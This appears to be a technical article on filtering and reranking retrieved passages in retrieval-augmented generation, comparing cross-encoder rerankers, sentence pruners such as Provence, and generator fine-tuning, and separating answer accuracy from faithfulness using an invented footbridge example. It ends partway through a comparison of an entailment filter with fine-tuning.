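# Training Models to Rank or Filter Retrieved Text Before Answering, and Whether It Makes Answers More Faithful

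## How a model answers from retrieved text, and what counts as faithful

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a document collection before it answers a question. Without passages, the model answers "closed-book", using only the parameters fixed in training, which hold nothing about a company's private files or yesterday's news. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term RAG in 2020. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters.

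Some retrieved passages have nothing to do with the question, and others cover the right subject but lack the answer. Many developers therefore put a trained filter between the retriever and the model that writes the answer. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, and about whether it ties answers more closely to the evidence or only makes them correct more often.

### One question, ten passages

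In an invented example, a user asks what year the footbridge in the town of Eskerby reopened after the flood. The collection holds newspaper pages, council papers and many other documents, split into passages of about a paragraph each. The retriever, which searches the collection, returns ten passages ranked by score.

| Rank | What the passage contains | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1999 council notice: the flood-damaged footbridge is due to reopen in spring 2000 | Hard distractor |
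| 2 | A local history: the footbridge first opened in 1911 | Hard distractor |
| 3 | A news report on houses that the January 1998 flood damaged | Hard distractor |
| 4 | A council report: the January 1998 flood carried away the central span; the council replaced it in steel and reopened the footbridge in May 2001 | Gold |
| 5 | A budget table: the footbridge repair cost £2 million | Hard distractor |
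| 6–10 | A bus timetable, a soup recipe, chess results, a camera review, a knitting glossary | Random |

A gold passage contains the evidence for the correct answer. A hard distractor is on the topic of the question but does not contain the answer, and a random passage is unrelated to the question. Random passages appear because a retriever set to return ten passages fills the list with the next-highest-scoring ones when it runs out of good matches. Researchers also insert them deliberately to test how they affect the answer.

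A filter scores the ten passages against the question and passes on passages 4, 1 and 2, in that order. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the question and those three passages in one prompt and produces "The footbridge reopened in May 2001." In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop, but each search still returns a list of passages like this one.

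### Why the first search is rough

Most retrievers of this kind are bi-encoders, which turn the question and each passage into separate vectors, or lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Since the passage vectors do not depend on the question, an operator can compute them all in advance, and a search only has to find the ones nearest the question's vector. A cross-encoder instead reads the question and one passage together, so it can relate every word of the question to every word of the passage. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* that cross-encoders rank passages better, but each question-passage pair requires a full run of the network.

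Cross-encoders are too slow for the first search. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that a cross-encoder needs about 65 hours on one graphics processor to compare every pair among 10,000 sentences, about 50 million comparisons. At that rate, a little over 200 pairs a second, matching one new question against the 40 million on Quora takes more than 50 hours. Precomputed vectors and a good index cut this to a few milliseconds. But a cross-encoder can rank a hundred candidates in half a second, so almost every large search system, according to Xu and colleagues, uses two stages. A fast model scans the whole collection for a few hundred or a thousand candidates, and a slow one reorders them. Developers tune the fast stage for recall, so that it misses little, and leave precision to the slow one.

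The Eskerby list shows this loss of precision. The council notice shares nearly all its vocabulary with the question, and the difference between "due to reopen" and "reopened" may barely change a vector, though the answer depends on it.

There is also a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there should be some query that returns exactly that set, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the documents inside it and those outside. Each set then needs a query vector of its own, and any two of these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart. Only so many points with that spacing fit on a sphere in d dimensions, which gives

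C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. With γ = 0.1, ten million documents and k = 100, the vectors need at least 521 dimensions. With k = 1,000 they need 4,257, and the largest vectors in research use have about 4,096. The bound does not identify the queries that will fail, and ordinary questions call for only a tiny share of the possible sets.

Real models fail much sooner. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short documents listing things that people like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each matching two documents. The best single-vector models found fewer than 60% of the matching documents in their top two results. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all the documents and queries in one prompt, got every query right. BM25, an old method that matches words, was close to perfect on a version with 50,000 documents. On the small set, however, its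 score fell by nearly 90% when synonyms replaced the original words.

### Where a filter can act

A filter can change the retriever's list in four ways. It can reorder the passages, for example by moving passage 4 from fourth place to first. A filter that scores or orders whole passages is called a reranker. A filter can also drop passages, keeping either a fixed number or a number that varies with the question, which Tang and colleagues call dynamic reranking. It can trim passages, for example by cutting the words about the steel span from passage 4 and leaving the date. A filter that trims is called a pruner. Finally, a filter can rewrite, replacing the three passages with a new sentence such as "The council planned to reopen the footbridge in spring 2000 and did so in May 2001." Researchers often call all of this denoising, and they also use the word when the generator does the same sorting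 internally.

These operations carry different risks. If passages are ranked badly, the generator still has all the text. If a passage is dropped, nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. Rewriting a passage may introduce an error that appears in no source, and the generator then receives only the faulty version.

### Relevant, sufficient, accurate, faithful

Relevance is the least precise of the terms. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Sufficient Context* that "relevant" can mean anything from sharing a topic with the question to containing the answer. Passages 1 to 5 are all relevant in the broadest sense, but only passage 4 contains the answer.

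Joren and colleagues propose a sharper notion, sufficient context. A question has sufficient context when there is a plausible answer to it given the information in the passages, where plausible means the right sort of answer, such as a year for the footbridge. Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages, so two may be sufficient together when neither is alone. In their example, a text that places a man in Paris does not establish which country he is in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence in which he takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient if there is no way to resolve the conflict.

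By design, the definition does not require the answer in the passages to be true, because a working system has no answer key. This also lets a language model label examples from the question and passages alone. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label 93% of the time.

Accuracy is how well the answer agrees with the known correct answer. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the supplied passages support. An answer can have either one without the other. Suppose the filter had kept passages 1, 2 and 3 and dropped the gold passage, and the generator still answered "2001" because its training data included the town's website. The answer is accurate, but its faithfulness is zero. Now suppose the filter kept the gold passage, but a misprint in it gave the year as 2010. If the generator answers "2010", the answer is fully faithful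 but wrong, even though the context was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A hard distractor can also lead to a faithful but inaccurate answer without any misprint. For example, passage 2 fully supports "The footbridge opened in 1911", but that statement does not answer the question.

*Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in ClimateGPT, a language model specialised in climate science. The retrieved passages supported only 30% of the claims in its answers, while the wider document collection supported 61%. Many of its claims were therefore correct, as far as the collection could show, but not supported by the passages in its prompt. When the model answered without any passages, the collection still supported 59% of its claims, so retrieval made little difference on this measure.

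Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, compared five generators on 200 questions about telecommunications documents. Qwen3.5 was the most faithful, at 0.859, but scored only 0.303 on factual correctness. The older Qwen3 was less faithful, at 0.780, but scored 0.380 on correctness. Poor retrieval probably explains part of this mismatch. The retriever put the right passage among its top three for only 28.5% of the questions, and a generator that sticks closely to passages without the answer will give faithful but incorrect answers.

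In the literature, "faithful" can also mean that the cited passage caused the model's answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a passage that supports this. The model may have produced "Berlin" from its parameters and added the citation afterwards, and the output would look the same. They call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiments up to 57% of citations showed it. Most researchers measure whether the passages support the answer, which is easier to check than what caused it, and "faithfulness" on its own means support by the supplied passages.

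### How researchers compute the scores

Recall at k measures the retriever, and Xu and colleagues define it as the fraction of all relevant documents that appear in the top k results. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) uses the same name for the proportion of questions with at least one relevant document in the top k, which other researchers call the hit rate. The two definitions give the same value when each question has a single gold passage. For the Eskerby question, recall is 0 at k = 3 and 1 at k = 5 and k = 10.

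Recall also limits what any filter can achieve, since a filter cannot keep a passage that the retriever never found. In the Khmer study, the hit rate at 10 was 0.385, so the marked passage was missing from the top ten candidates for about six in ten questions, and reordering those candidates could not have supplied it to the generator.

nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results, measures the order of the list. Each relevant passage earns its relevance grade divided by the base-2 logarithm of its rank plus one, so a low place earns less. The score is the sum of these gains divided by the sum that the best possible order would earn, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the gold passage has grade 1 and every other passage 0, the retriever's list earns 1 / log₂(5) = 0.43. The ideal list, with the gold passage on top, earns 1 / log₂(2) = 1, so nDCG@10 is 0.43.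 A reranker that moves the gold passage to first place raises it to 1.0.

Changing the grades can change nDCG even when the list stays the same. If the gold passage gets a 3 and the council notice at rank 1 gets a 1 for being on topic, the same list has a DCG of 1 + 3/2.32 = 2.29 against an ideal of 3 + 1/1.58 = 3.63, so its nDCG is 0.63. nDCG also doesn't penalise bad passages ranked below the good ones. With the gold passage first and only that passage graded relevant, the score is 1.0 whether the other nine are harmless or badly misleading.

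Exact match measures accuracy by scoring an answer 1 if it is the same string as the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "2001", the answer "in May 2001" scores 0. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. In this example those shares are one third and one, so F1 is 0.5. For longer answers, researchers often ask a language model whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing.

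The usual faithfulness score comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, and has two steps. A language model first splits the answer into short, separate claims. It then checks each claim against the passages and returns yes or no. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Suppose the generator had written more about the footbridge than the date:

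| Claim in the answer | Support in passages 4, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| The footbridge reopened in May 2001 | Yes, passage 4 |
| The January 1998 flood carried away its central span | Yes, passage 4 |
| The council replaced the span in steel | Yes, passage 4 |
| The repair cost £2 million | No |

Three of the four claims have support, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. The unsupported claim, the cost, is true and appears in passage 5, but the filter had dropped that passage. Scored against all ten retrieved passages, the same answer would get 1.0. Anyone comparing faithfulness with and without a filter therefore has to specify which passages count as evidence. Under the definition above, they are the passages the generator received.

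Es and colleagues tested their faithfulness score on pairs of answers and found that it picked the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time, though *ragR* (2026), which compared a similar score with two annotators, found more disagreement over unsupported statements. Abstention, where the generator states that it cannot answer from the passages, is hard to score with either exact match or faithfulness. Exact match counts it as an error even when the passages are insufficient and declining is the right response. The faithfulness score is undefined for an answer that makes no claims, because it divides by the number of claims, so researchers have to choose a convention for counting such answers.

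### Three positions

The Eskerby generator needed one passage, but the retriever returned ten. Some researchers would train a separate model to rank, drop or trim the passages before the generator reads them. Others would train the generator itself on mixtures of useful and useless passages, so that it learns to sort the evidence as it answers. A third group would do neither and rely on better retrieval and a stronger generator. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) recommends this approach for software engineering tasks, favoring a generator with a long context window over reranking and compression.

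## The case for a separate model that ranks or trims passages

A language model has to process every word of its prompt before it answers, and in a RAG system most of those words are retrieved text. The first argument for a separate filter is that it reduces this computation by removing some of the retrieved text before it reaches the generator. The filter can be far smaller than the generator. *RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) puts a filter of 110 million parameters in front of a generator of 20 billion.

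Supporters of a separate model also value its independence from the generator. Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provence* that retraining a generator to cope with bad passages takes a lot of computing and may be impossible if the generator is a closed commercial model. A developer can put a filter in front of any generator and keep the same filter when the generator changes.

Some evidence suggests that filters carry over in this way. Xu and colleagues trained theirs with the small language model GPT-2, then ran them with GPT-J, which is about fifty times larger. They tested how well GPT-J predicted the next words of a text, using perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the real words. GPT-J scored 11.44 with no retrieved text, 10.57 with one whole passage of 141 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 10.73 with a 31-token sentence that the filter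 had picked out of five passages. The sentence gave about four-fifths of the whole passage's benefit at under a quarter of its length.

A separate filter also leaves a record of what it kept. If the Eskerby system answers "2000", an engineer can open the filter's output and check whether passage 4 is still there. It is harder to tell whether a generator overlooked a passage while answering.

### How a reranker scores a passage

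The most common filter is a cross-encoder reranker. *XProvence* (Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The reranker joins the tokens of the question and one passage into a single sequence, with a start marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. A neural network gives each token a vector and revises it at every layer, where it can draw on the vectors of all the other tokens in both texts. After the last layer, a linear layer turns the start marker's vector, which has drawn on the whole sequence, into a single relevance score.

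The reranker does this for every candidate and sorts them by score. Suppose passage 4 of the Eskerby list scores 0.96, passage 1 scores 0.70, passage 2 scores 0.35 and the rest score below 0.2. Keeping the top three sends on passages 4, 1 and 2. Keeping everything above 0.5 sends on only 4 and 1, which sends less text but works only if a score of 0.5 means about the same thing for different questions.

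### One at a time, in pairs or as a list

This kind of cross-encoder is a pointwise reranker, because it judges each passage alone. A general language model can do the same job if prompted suitably. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers*, a 2025 paper on the computing cost of such models, describes two ways to score a passage. One is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the passage is relevant, and the other is the probability that the model generates the question after reading the passage.

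Pairwise rerankers take two passages at a time and pick the more relevant one. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, so many systems use a sorting algorithm that needs fewer comparisons. Sorting assumes the preferences are consistent, but *Rank-K* (2025) notes that a model can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Listwise rerankers put many passages in one prompt and have the model write out their labels in order of relevance. Since a hundred passages may not fit, the usual method is a sliding window. The model sorts the bottom 20 candidates, the window moves up by 10, and the model sorts again, so a good passage can move from the bottom of the list to the top.

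| Method | Passages per call | Calls for 10 candidates | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Pairwise, every pair | 2 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Pairwise, inside a sorting algorithm | 2 | about 33 | about 660 |
| Listwise, window of 20 moving by 10 | up to 20 | 1 | 9 |

The number of calls alone is a poor measure of compute. In a listwise call, a large model reads up to 20 passages and writes its answer token by token, while a cross-encoder call is one pass through a small network, and a GPU can run many of these passes at once.

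*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) rates listwise ranking as more accurate than pointwise or pairwise ranking, but also as the most sensitive to the order of the input passages. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for long lists. The study reranked the same 100 BM25 candidates with each method on 14 datasets. On web-search questions from 2019, BM25's own order had an nDCG@10 of 0.497. GPT-4o-mini raised this to 0.748 when it graded passages from 0 to 3, but only to 0.518 when it had to choose the most relevant passage from all 100.

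MiniLM-L6, a cross-encoder with six layers, scored 0.732 on those questions, about the same as RankZephyr, a listwise reranker with seven billion parameters, which scored 0.731. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that small supervised models remain the standard in production because they are efficient. However, MiniLM-L6 did worse than BM25 on five of six datasets that require heavier reasoning. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities without generating text. In its grading mode, Jev ranked about as well as GPT-4o-mini while running up to 28 times faster and costing 80% less.

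### What a reranker learns from

Rerankers learn from question-passage pairs labeled for relevance. The usual source is MS MARCO, a collection of real web-search questions for which people marked passages that answer them. Its document-ranking version, which Chirkova and colleagues used, has 370,000 training questions and 3.2 million web documents. The negative examples are typically passages that a retriever ranks highly but that nobody marked, because unrelated passages would be too easy to reject.

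The standard pointwise loss is binary cross-entropy. If p is the model's score for a pair, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a relevant passage and 0 for an irrelevant one, each pair adds

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

to the loss. With the Eskerby scores, the gold passage at 0.96 adds 0.04 and the council notice at 0.70 adds 1.20. Nearly all the pressure in that training step therefore goes into lowering the score of the notice.

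Trainers can also use a contrastive loss, which sets one relevant passage with score s⁺ against several irrelevant ones with scores s⁻:

−log [ exp(s⁺) / ( exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻) ) ]

Only the gap between the scores matters here. Another option is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's judgments. RankZephyr, for example, learned from rankings that GPT-4 produced.

### Early filters that cut inside the passage

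Marks on whole passages do not tell a model which sentences to keep. The first pruners got their sentence labels from the known answers in question-answering datasets. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for a system called FILCO. They split the passages for each training question into sentences and chose the best one by one of three tests:

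- **String inclusion** takes the first sentence that contains the answer as written. For the Eskerby question that could be a line in a bus timetable dated 2001.
- **Word overlap** compares each sentence's words with those of the answer, or with the claim in a fact-checking task, and takes the closest match if its F1 is above 0.5.
- **Conditional cross-mutual information** divides the probability that the generator gives the correct answer with the sentence in its prompt by the probability without it. A ratio above 1 means the sentence helps.

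They then trained a model to produce the chosen sentence from only the question and the passages, since the answer isn't known when the system is running. String inclusion gave the best labels for short factual answers, word overlap for dialogue, and the probability ratio for most of the harder tasks, such as fact-checking.

FILCO shortened the generator's input by 44% to 64%. With one retrieved passage, it raised exact match on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, by 4.3 points with the generator FLAN-T5 and by 8.6 with Llama 2. On TriviaQA, the gains were only 1.1 and 0.2 points. With five passages and FLAN-T5, the Natural Questions score rose from 47.6 to 61.8. However, Wang and colleagues also trained each generator on the filtered text, so these gains do not show how the filter would affect an off-the-shelf generator. All six of their datasets draw on Wikipedia.

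RECOMP, the system with the 110-million-parameter filter, does not change the generator and comes in two versions. The extractive version compares a vector for each sentence with a vector for the question, as a bi-encoder does, and keeps the top few sentences. To train it, Xu, Shi and Choi put candidate sentences into the generator's prompt one at a time, then used the most helpful one as the positive example and the others as negatives in a contrastive loss. The abstractive version, with 775 million parameters, writes a summary, or returns an empty one when the passages don't help. It was trained on GPT-3.5 summaries, keeping only those that improved the generator's output. On question answering, the best RECOMP filter cut the text to between 5% and 10% of its length and lowered the score by less than 10% in relative terms.

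These designs have practical drawbacks. The extractive version needs the number of sentences to keep set in advance, though one question may need none and another five. The abstractive version writes its summary token by token, which is slow, and the summary can include claims that no passage contains.

*DSLR* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) trims passages without extra training. It splits a passage into sentences, scores each against the question with an existing reranker, deletes those below a threshold and puts the rest back in their original order. Over six datasets, with one retrieved passage and Llama 2 13B as the generator, average accuracy rose from 40.6 to 44.7 and average passage length fell from 398 tokens to 183. With ten passages on Natural Questions, accuracy barely changed, but the text shrank from 1,713 tokens to 577 and the time per question fell from 7.4 seconds to 5.4.

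The best threshold varied by question. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, a looser threshold scored 29.9 and the stricter standard one 29.4, while choosing the best threshold for each question would have scored 34.1. Hwang and colleagues also tested RECOMP on subjects outside its training data and report a decline from 54 to 47.9 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ.

DSLR's remaining weakness is that it scores each sentence alone. For example, the Eskerby council report might read: "The January 1998 flood carried away the footbridge's central span. The council replaced it in steel and reopened the crossing in May 2001." The second sentence contains the answer but doesn't mention the footbridge or the flood, so a reranker that reads it alone may well give it a low score.

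### Provence: ranking and trimming in one pass

Provence reads the question and the whole passage together, so it can connect "the crossing" with the footbridge in the sentence before. Chirkova and colleagues noticed that a pruner of this kind takes the same input as a cross-encoder reranker, so they built one model to do both jobs, with two output layers, or heads. The ranking head turns the start marker's vector into a relevance score, as in any cross-encoder. The pruning head turns each passage token's vector into a probability that the token should stay.

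Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model, produced the labels for Provence's pruning head. Chirkova and colleagues cut MS MARCO documents into passages of one to ten sentences and retrieved five for each training question. They told Llama to answer the question using only the passage and cite the sentences it relied on, or to write "No answer". They labeled cited sentences "keep" and all others "drop", and discarded the roughly one in ten examples where Llama answered without citing anything. They also tried asking for a plain list of relevant sentences, but the citations gave more consistent labels. Provence therefore learns which sentences Llama would cite, along with any mistakes Llama makes.

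Training starts from a reranker that already works. The loss for a batch of passages is

L = Σₙ [ −Σₖ log P(yₙₖ | zₙₖ) + λ (sₙ − zₙ₀)² ]

The first term is cross-entropy over the tokens, where yₙₖ is the keep-or-drop label of token k in passage n and zₙₖ is the model's output for it. The second term protects the ranking by penalizing the squared difference between sₙ, the score that the original reranker gave the passage, and zₙ₀, the new model's score. Chirkova and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.05, the smallest value that did not noticeably damage the ranking.

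The protection worked, as nDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) averaged 55.9 for Provence and 55.4 for the original reranker across 13 public search collections.

When the system is running, an operator chooses a threshold such as 0.1 or 0.5, and every token with a higher probability counts as one to keep. Deleting single tokens would leave broken text, so Provence keeps or drops whole sentences, and keeps a sentence only if more than half of its tokens pass. It can keep any number of sentences, from none to all. In the example, it keeps the sentence about the steel span and the reopening. The reranker's usual work already includes the computation needed for this decision.

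As a stand-alone pruner, Provence took 25 seconds to process the passages for 50 questions, compared with 499 seconds for RECOMP's summarising version and 12 seconds for its sentence-picking version. With about half the text removed, generators ran 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on single questions and about twice as fast on batches of 256.

### What Provence saved and what it lost

Chirkova and colleagues tested Provence on seven question sets without tuning it on any of them. For six sets, the "full context" was the top five passages from a strong retriever and reranker. For the seventh, RGB, it was five news passages supplied with the dataset. Llama-2-7B-chat generated the answers, and a second language model judged them against short reference answers. The table compares the version of Provence that has the ranking head, at the 0.1 threshold, with the DSLR and extractive RECOMP settings that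 removed the closest amount of text. Brackets show the share of text removed.

| Question set | Full context | Provence | DSLR | RECOMP (extractive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 71.8 | 72.4 (62%) | 70.4 (61%) | 68.2 (60%) |
| HotpotQA (needs several facts) | 57.0 | 56.7 (66%) | 52.9 (76%) | 53.4 (58%) |
| TyDi QA (general questions) | 73.9 | 70.5 (63%) | 70.7 (62%) | 67.0 (63%) |
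| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 57.8 | 59.3 (69%) | 58.5 (72%) | 52.3 (75%) |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 80.7 | 80.6 (49%) | 79.2 (47%) | 78.4 (55%) |
| Syllabus QA (course logistics) | 52.9 | 49.8 (61%) | 47.2 (55%) | 42.7 (61%) |
| RGB (news) | 93.5 | 94.4 (61%) | 95.8 (57%) | 94.4 (63%) |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from BioASQ, which covers a specialist subject. Provence removed 49% of the text there, and the score moved from 80.7 to 80.6. At the stricter threshold it removed 67% and still scored 80.3. Provence stays within about a point and a half of the full-text score on five of the seven datasets and usually beats its rivals at a similar level of pruning, though DSLR matches it on TyDi QA and does slightly better on RGB. Pruners that delete individual words scored worse. LLMLingua2, which trims words without using the question, removed 45% of the Syllabus QA text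 and scored 43.4.

Provence's pruning hurt answers most clearly on Syllabus QA, where the score fell from 52.9 to 49.8, or about 34 more wrong answers on 1,100 questions. Part of the reason may be that a syllabus is full of lists and dates, which split badly into sentences. But the stricter threshold, which removed 77% of the text, scored 51.0, higher than the gentler one. The same happened on TyDi QA, where the score rose from 70.5 at the gentler threshold to 73.6 at the stricter one. Since deleting more text should not restore lost evidence, differences of two or three points in this table may be partly due to chance, or to how a particular generator reacts to a particular cut.

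The results support pruning as a way to cut costs, since an operator can remove half or more of the retrieved text and usually get answers of about the same quality. They give weaker evidence that pruning improves answers, because the gains are small where there are any. The judge compared answers only with a reference answer, so the results do not measure faithfulness. Every system in the comparison received the same reranked passages, so the table tests only the pruning, not the ranking before it.

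The generator matters too. Chirkova and colleagues chose a weaker one that depends more on its passages, as a harder test for a pruner, and report similar results with other generators. Still, results from a 2023 model are an uncertain guide to how much a far stronger one would gain or lose from pruning.

The Provence paper also tests whether an answer's position matters by inserting one- or two-sentence answers at random places in 100 Wikipedia passages. Provence usually kept the answer and little else, but it missed more often when the answer came at the very start or end, because the training data had few such examples. It also processes each passage separately, so if passage A names a bridge's architect and passage B gives the architect's birthplace, Provence has to evaluate B without the information in A.

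### XProvence: the same design in other languages

Provence learned only from English text. Mohamed and colleagues extended it by starting from BGE-M3, a reranker that handles more than 100 languages. They compared three sources of training data: Provence's English data, the same data machine-translated into 16 languages, and a set of Wikipedia questions originally in those 16 languages, whose sentence labels came from a multilingual model.

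The English data did as well as the translations, and better than the multilingual Wikipedia questions. Apparently, the base model had learned enough about how languages correspond for training in English to carry over to other languages, and varied web text helped more than native-language questions from a single source. Mohamed and colleagues still used the translated data for the released model.

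On two multilingual datasets that draw on Wikipedia, XProvence removed 40% to 60% of the text with no loss in answer quality. This was also true for languages missing from the pruning data and for questions in a different language from the passages. It could remove less text without a loss on medical exam questions and questions about shop products, because those datasets supply a gold passage with each question, which left less to remove. XProvence beat DSLR on every dataset except the product questions. Ranking quality barely changed, with nDCG@10 on one multilingual benchmark going from 74.5 to 74.3.

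The main measure on the Wikipedia sets was the share of the reference answer's three-letter sequences that also appear in the generated answer. It works for many languages but, like Provence's judge, it measures accuracy rather than faithfulness.

### Relevance is not the same as usefulness

Rerankers learn to recognise passages that people would call relevant, but a relevant passage doesn't always help the generator answer correctly. The Eskerby council notice, for example, is highly relevant but makes the generator more likely to give the wrong year. A relevant passage can also repeat what another has already established, or hedge too much to settle the question. Some experiments have found that reranking raises the share of misleading passages at the top of the list.

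*Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking quality with answer quality on 2,724 questions from Natural Questions, with BM25 supplying five candidate passages for each. When the generator received all five, reranking them with a cross-encoder raised nDCG from 0.082 to 0.101 but left the answers' F1 at 0.230. Reranking improved answers only when the generator could take a single passage, raising F1 from 0.176 to 0.221.

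Their alternative, Information Gain Pruning, asks how much a passage reduces the generator's uncertainty. It works in four steps:

1. The generator starts to answer the question with no passage, for at most 32 tokens. At each token, the system takes the 128 most likely next tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and computes their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread out and low when one token dominates. Dividing by log 128 puts the result between 0 and 1, and the average over all tokens is the normalised uncertainty, NU(q).
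2. The generator does the same with one candidate passage d in the prompt, which gives NU(q | d), and repeats this for every candidate.
3. The information gain of each passage is IG(d, q) = NU(q) − NU(q | d). A positive value means that the passage made the generator more certain.
4. The system sorts the passages by gain, deletes those below a threshold, for which 0.05 worked well, and passes on what is left up to the usual limit.

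Over five question sets with a limit of five passages, Information Gain Pruning raised average F1 from 0.288 to 0.322 and cut the final prompt from 837 tokens to 203. With a limit of one passage, F1 was 0.221 for plain BM25, 0.274 for a cross-encoder and 0.312 for Information Gain Pruning. The method also improved F1 with a different retriever, and on Natural Questions a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with the method beat a 7-billion-parameter one without it. Nearly all of the benefit came from deleting passages, since F1 stayed at 0.288 when Song and colleagues used information gain only to reorder the five passages.

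That comparison is somewhat unfair to the rerankers, which at a limit of five could only reorder the same five passages. A cross-encoder with its own cut-off for dropping passages would have been a fairer comparison.

The token counts also show how severe the pruning was. A passage adds about 155 tokens to the prompt, and the question and instructions take about 60, so a 203-token prompt held slightly less than one passage on average. With a limit of one passage, the average prompt was 115 tokens, so roughly two in three questions must have reached the generator with no passage. Some of the improvement probably comes from letting the model answer from memory when the retrieved text is poor, which can make an answer more accurate but not more faithful.

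Information Gain Pruning also gives up some of the advantages of a separate filter. It needs no training, but it uses the generator to score passages, which takes six runs for five candidates before the generator starts the answer. Those runs read all five passages, about 775 tokens, which is more than the 634 that the shorter prompt saves. Song and colleagues count only the final prompt, and argue that the scoring runs can be done in parallel and take about as much computation as other methods that use a language model as the scorer. The right threshold also depends on the generator, so developers have to find it again when they change models, and the method works only with a generator whose token probabilities are available.

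A generator can also be certain and wrong, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. In a simplified version of the Eskerby case, the generator chooses among four years. With no passage it gives each a probability of 0.25, so its normalised uncertainty is 1. The gold passage raises the probability of 2001 to 0.97, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.12, a gain of 0.88. The council notice, read by itself, raises the probability of 2000, the wrong year, to 0.90, a gain of 0.69. Both gains exceed a threshold of 0.05, so if BM25 had missed the council report, the notice would go to the generator as the best evidence available.

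## The case for training the answering model to sort the evidence itself

Information Gain Pruning uses the generator to judge passages without changing its parameters. Other researchers fine-tune the generator, training it further on examples that mix useful and useless passages so that it learns to handle both.

One argument for training the answering model to sort the evidence is that a passage's value depends on the model that reads it. Suppose the Eskerby council report said only that the council "reopened the crossing in May 2001". A generator whose training data covered the town could identify the crossing from that sentence alone, while another would also need the sentence about the flood. A reranker trained on MS MARCO gives the sentence the same score whichever generator reads it.

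Also, if a filter wrongly drops passage 4, the generator cannot get it back. A generator that reads all ten passages can give the soup recipe little weight and still use passage 4. It can also compare the 1999 notice, which announces a plan, with the later report of the event. A filter that scores each passage separately does not compare them.

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* that small filter models lack the capacity to pick out relevant text, while a generator such as Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, should have it. In their example, the passage describes Bob as exhausted and the question is how Bob feels. To recognize that "exhausted" matters, a network has to connect it with "Bob" in the passage and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens,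 compares tokens only two at a time, so larger combinations have to build up over several layers. The paper cites a theoretical result that at least one of the network's width, depth, vector size or numerical precision must grow as a power of the text's length.

The theoretical result does not give the length at which a particular filter starts to fail, and small filters do better in practice than the argument suggests. MiniLM, with only six layers, did about as well as a far larger reranker on web questions, though it did worse on questions that need heavier reasoning, which fits Liu and colleagues' argument.

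### A filter and a fine-tuned model on the same questions

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two approaches in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They wanted retrieved text to help when it is relevant and do no harm when it is not. They tested Llama 2 13B as the generator on 500 questions from each of five datasets, four of them "multi-hop", meaning that answering a question requires several facts.

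Their filter relied on entailment, which holds when one text establishes another. The system answered each question twice, once with a retrieved passage and once closed-book. A separate model with 407 million parameters then estimated the probability that the passage entailed the answer the generator had written from it. If the probability was at least 0.5, the system kept that answer, and otherwise it returned the closed-book one. For multi-hop questions, Llama answered a series of smaller questions, and every intermediate answer had to pass the same check.

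The fine-tuned version of Llama was trained on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, or on about 500 from each of two multi-hop question sets. Each training step included the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for another question, with equal probability. Training took a few hours at most.

Without either remedy, Google's top result raised Llama's scores on three datasets and lowered them on the other two. Those two include questions that require unstated steps, such as "Could Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift a rhinoceros?" Random passages cut scores by more than 10 points on average. The entailment filter prevented the harm but reduced the benefit on the datasets where retrieval had helped.

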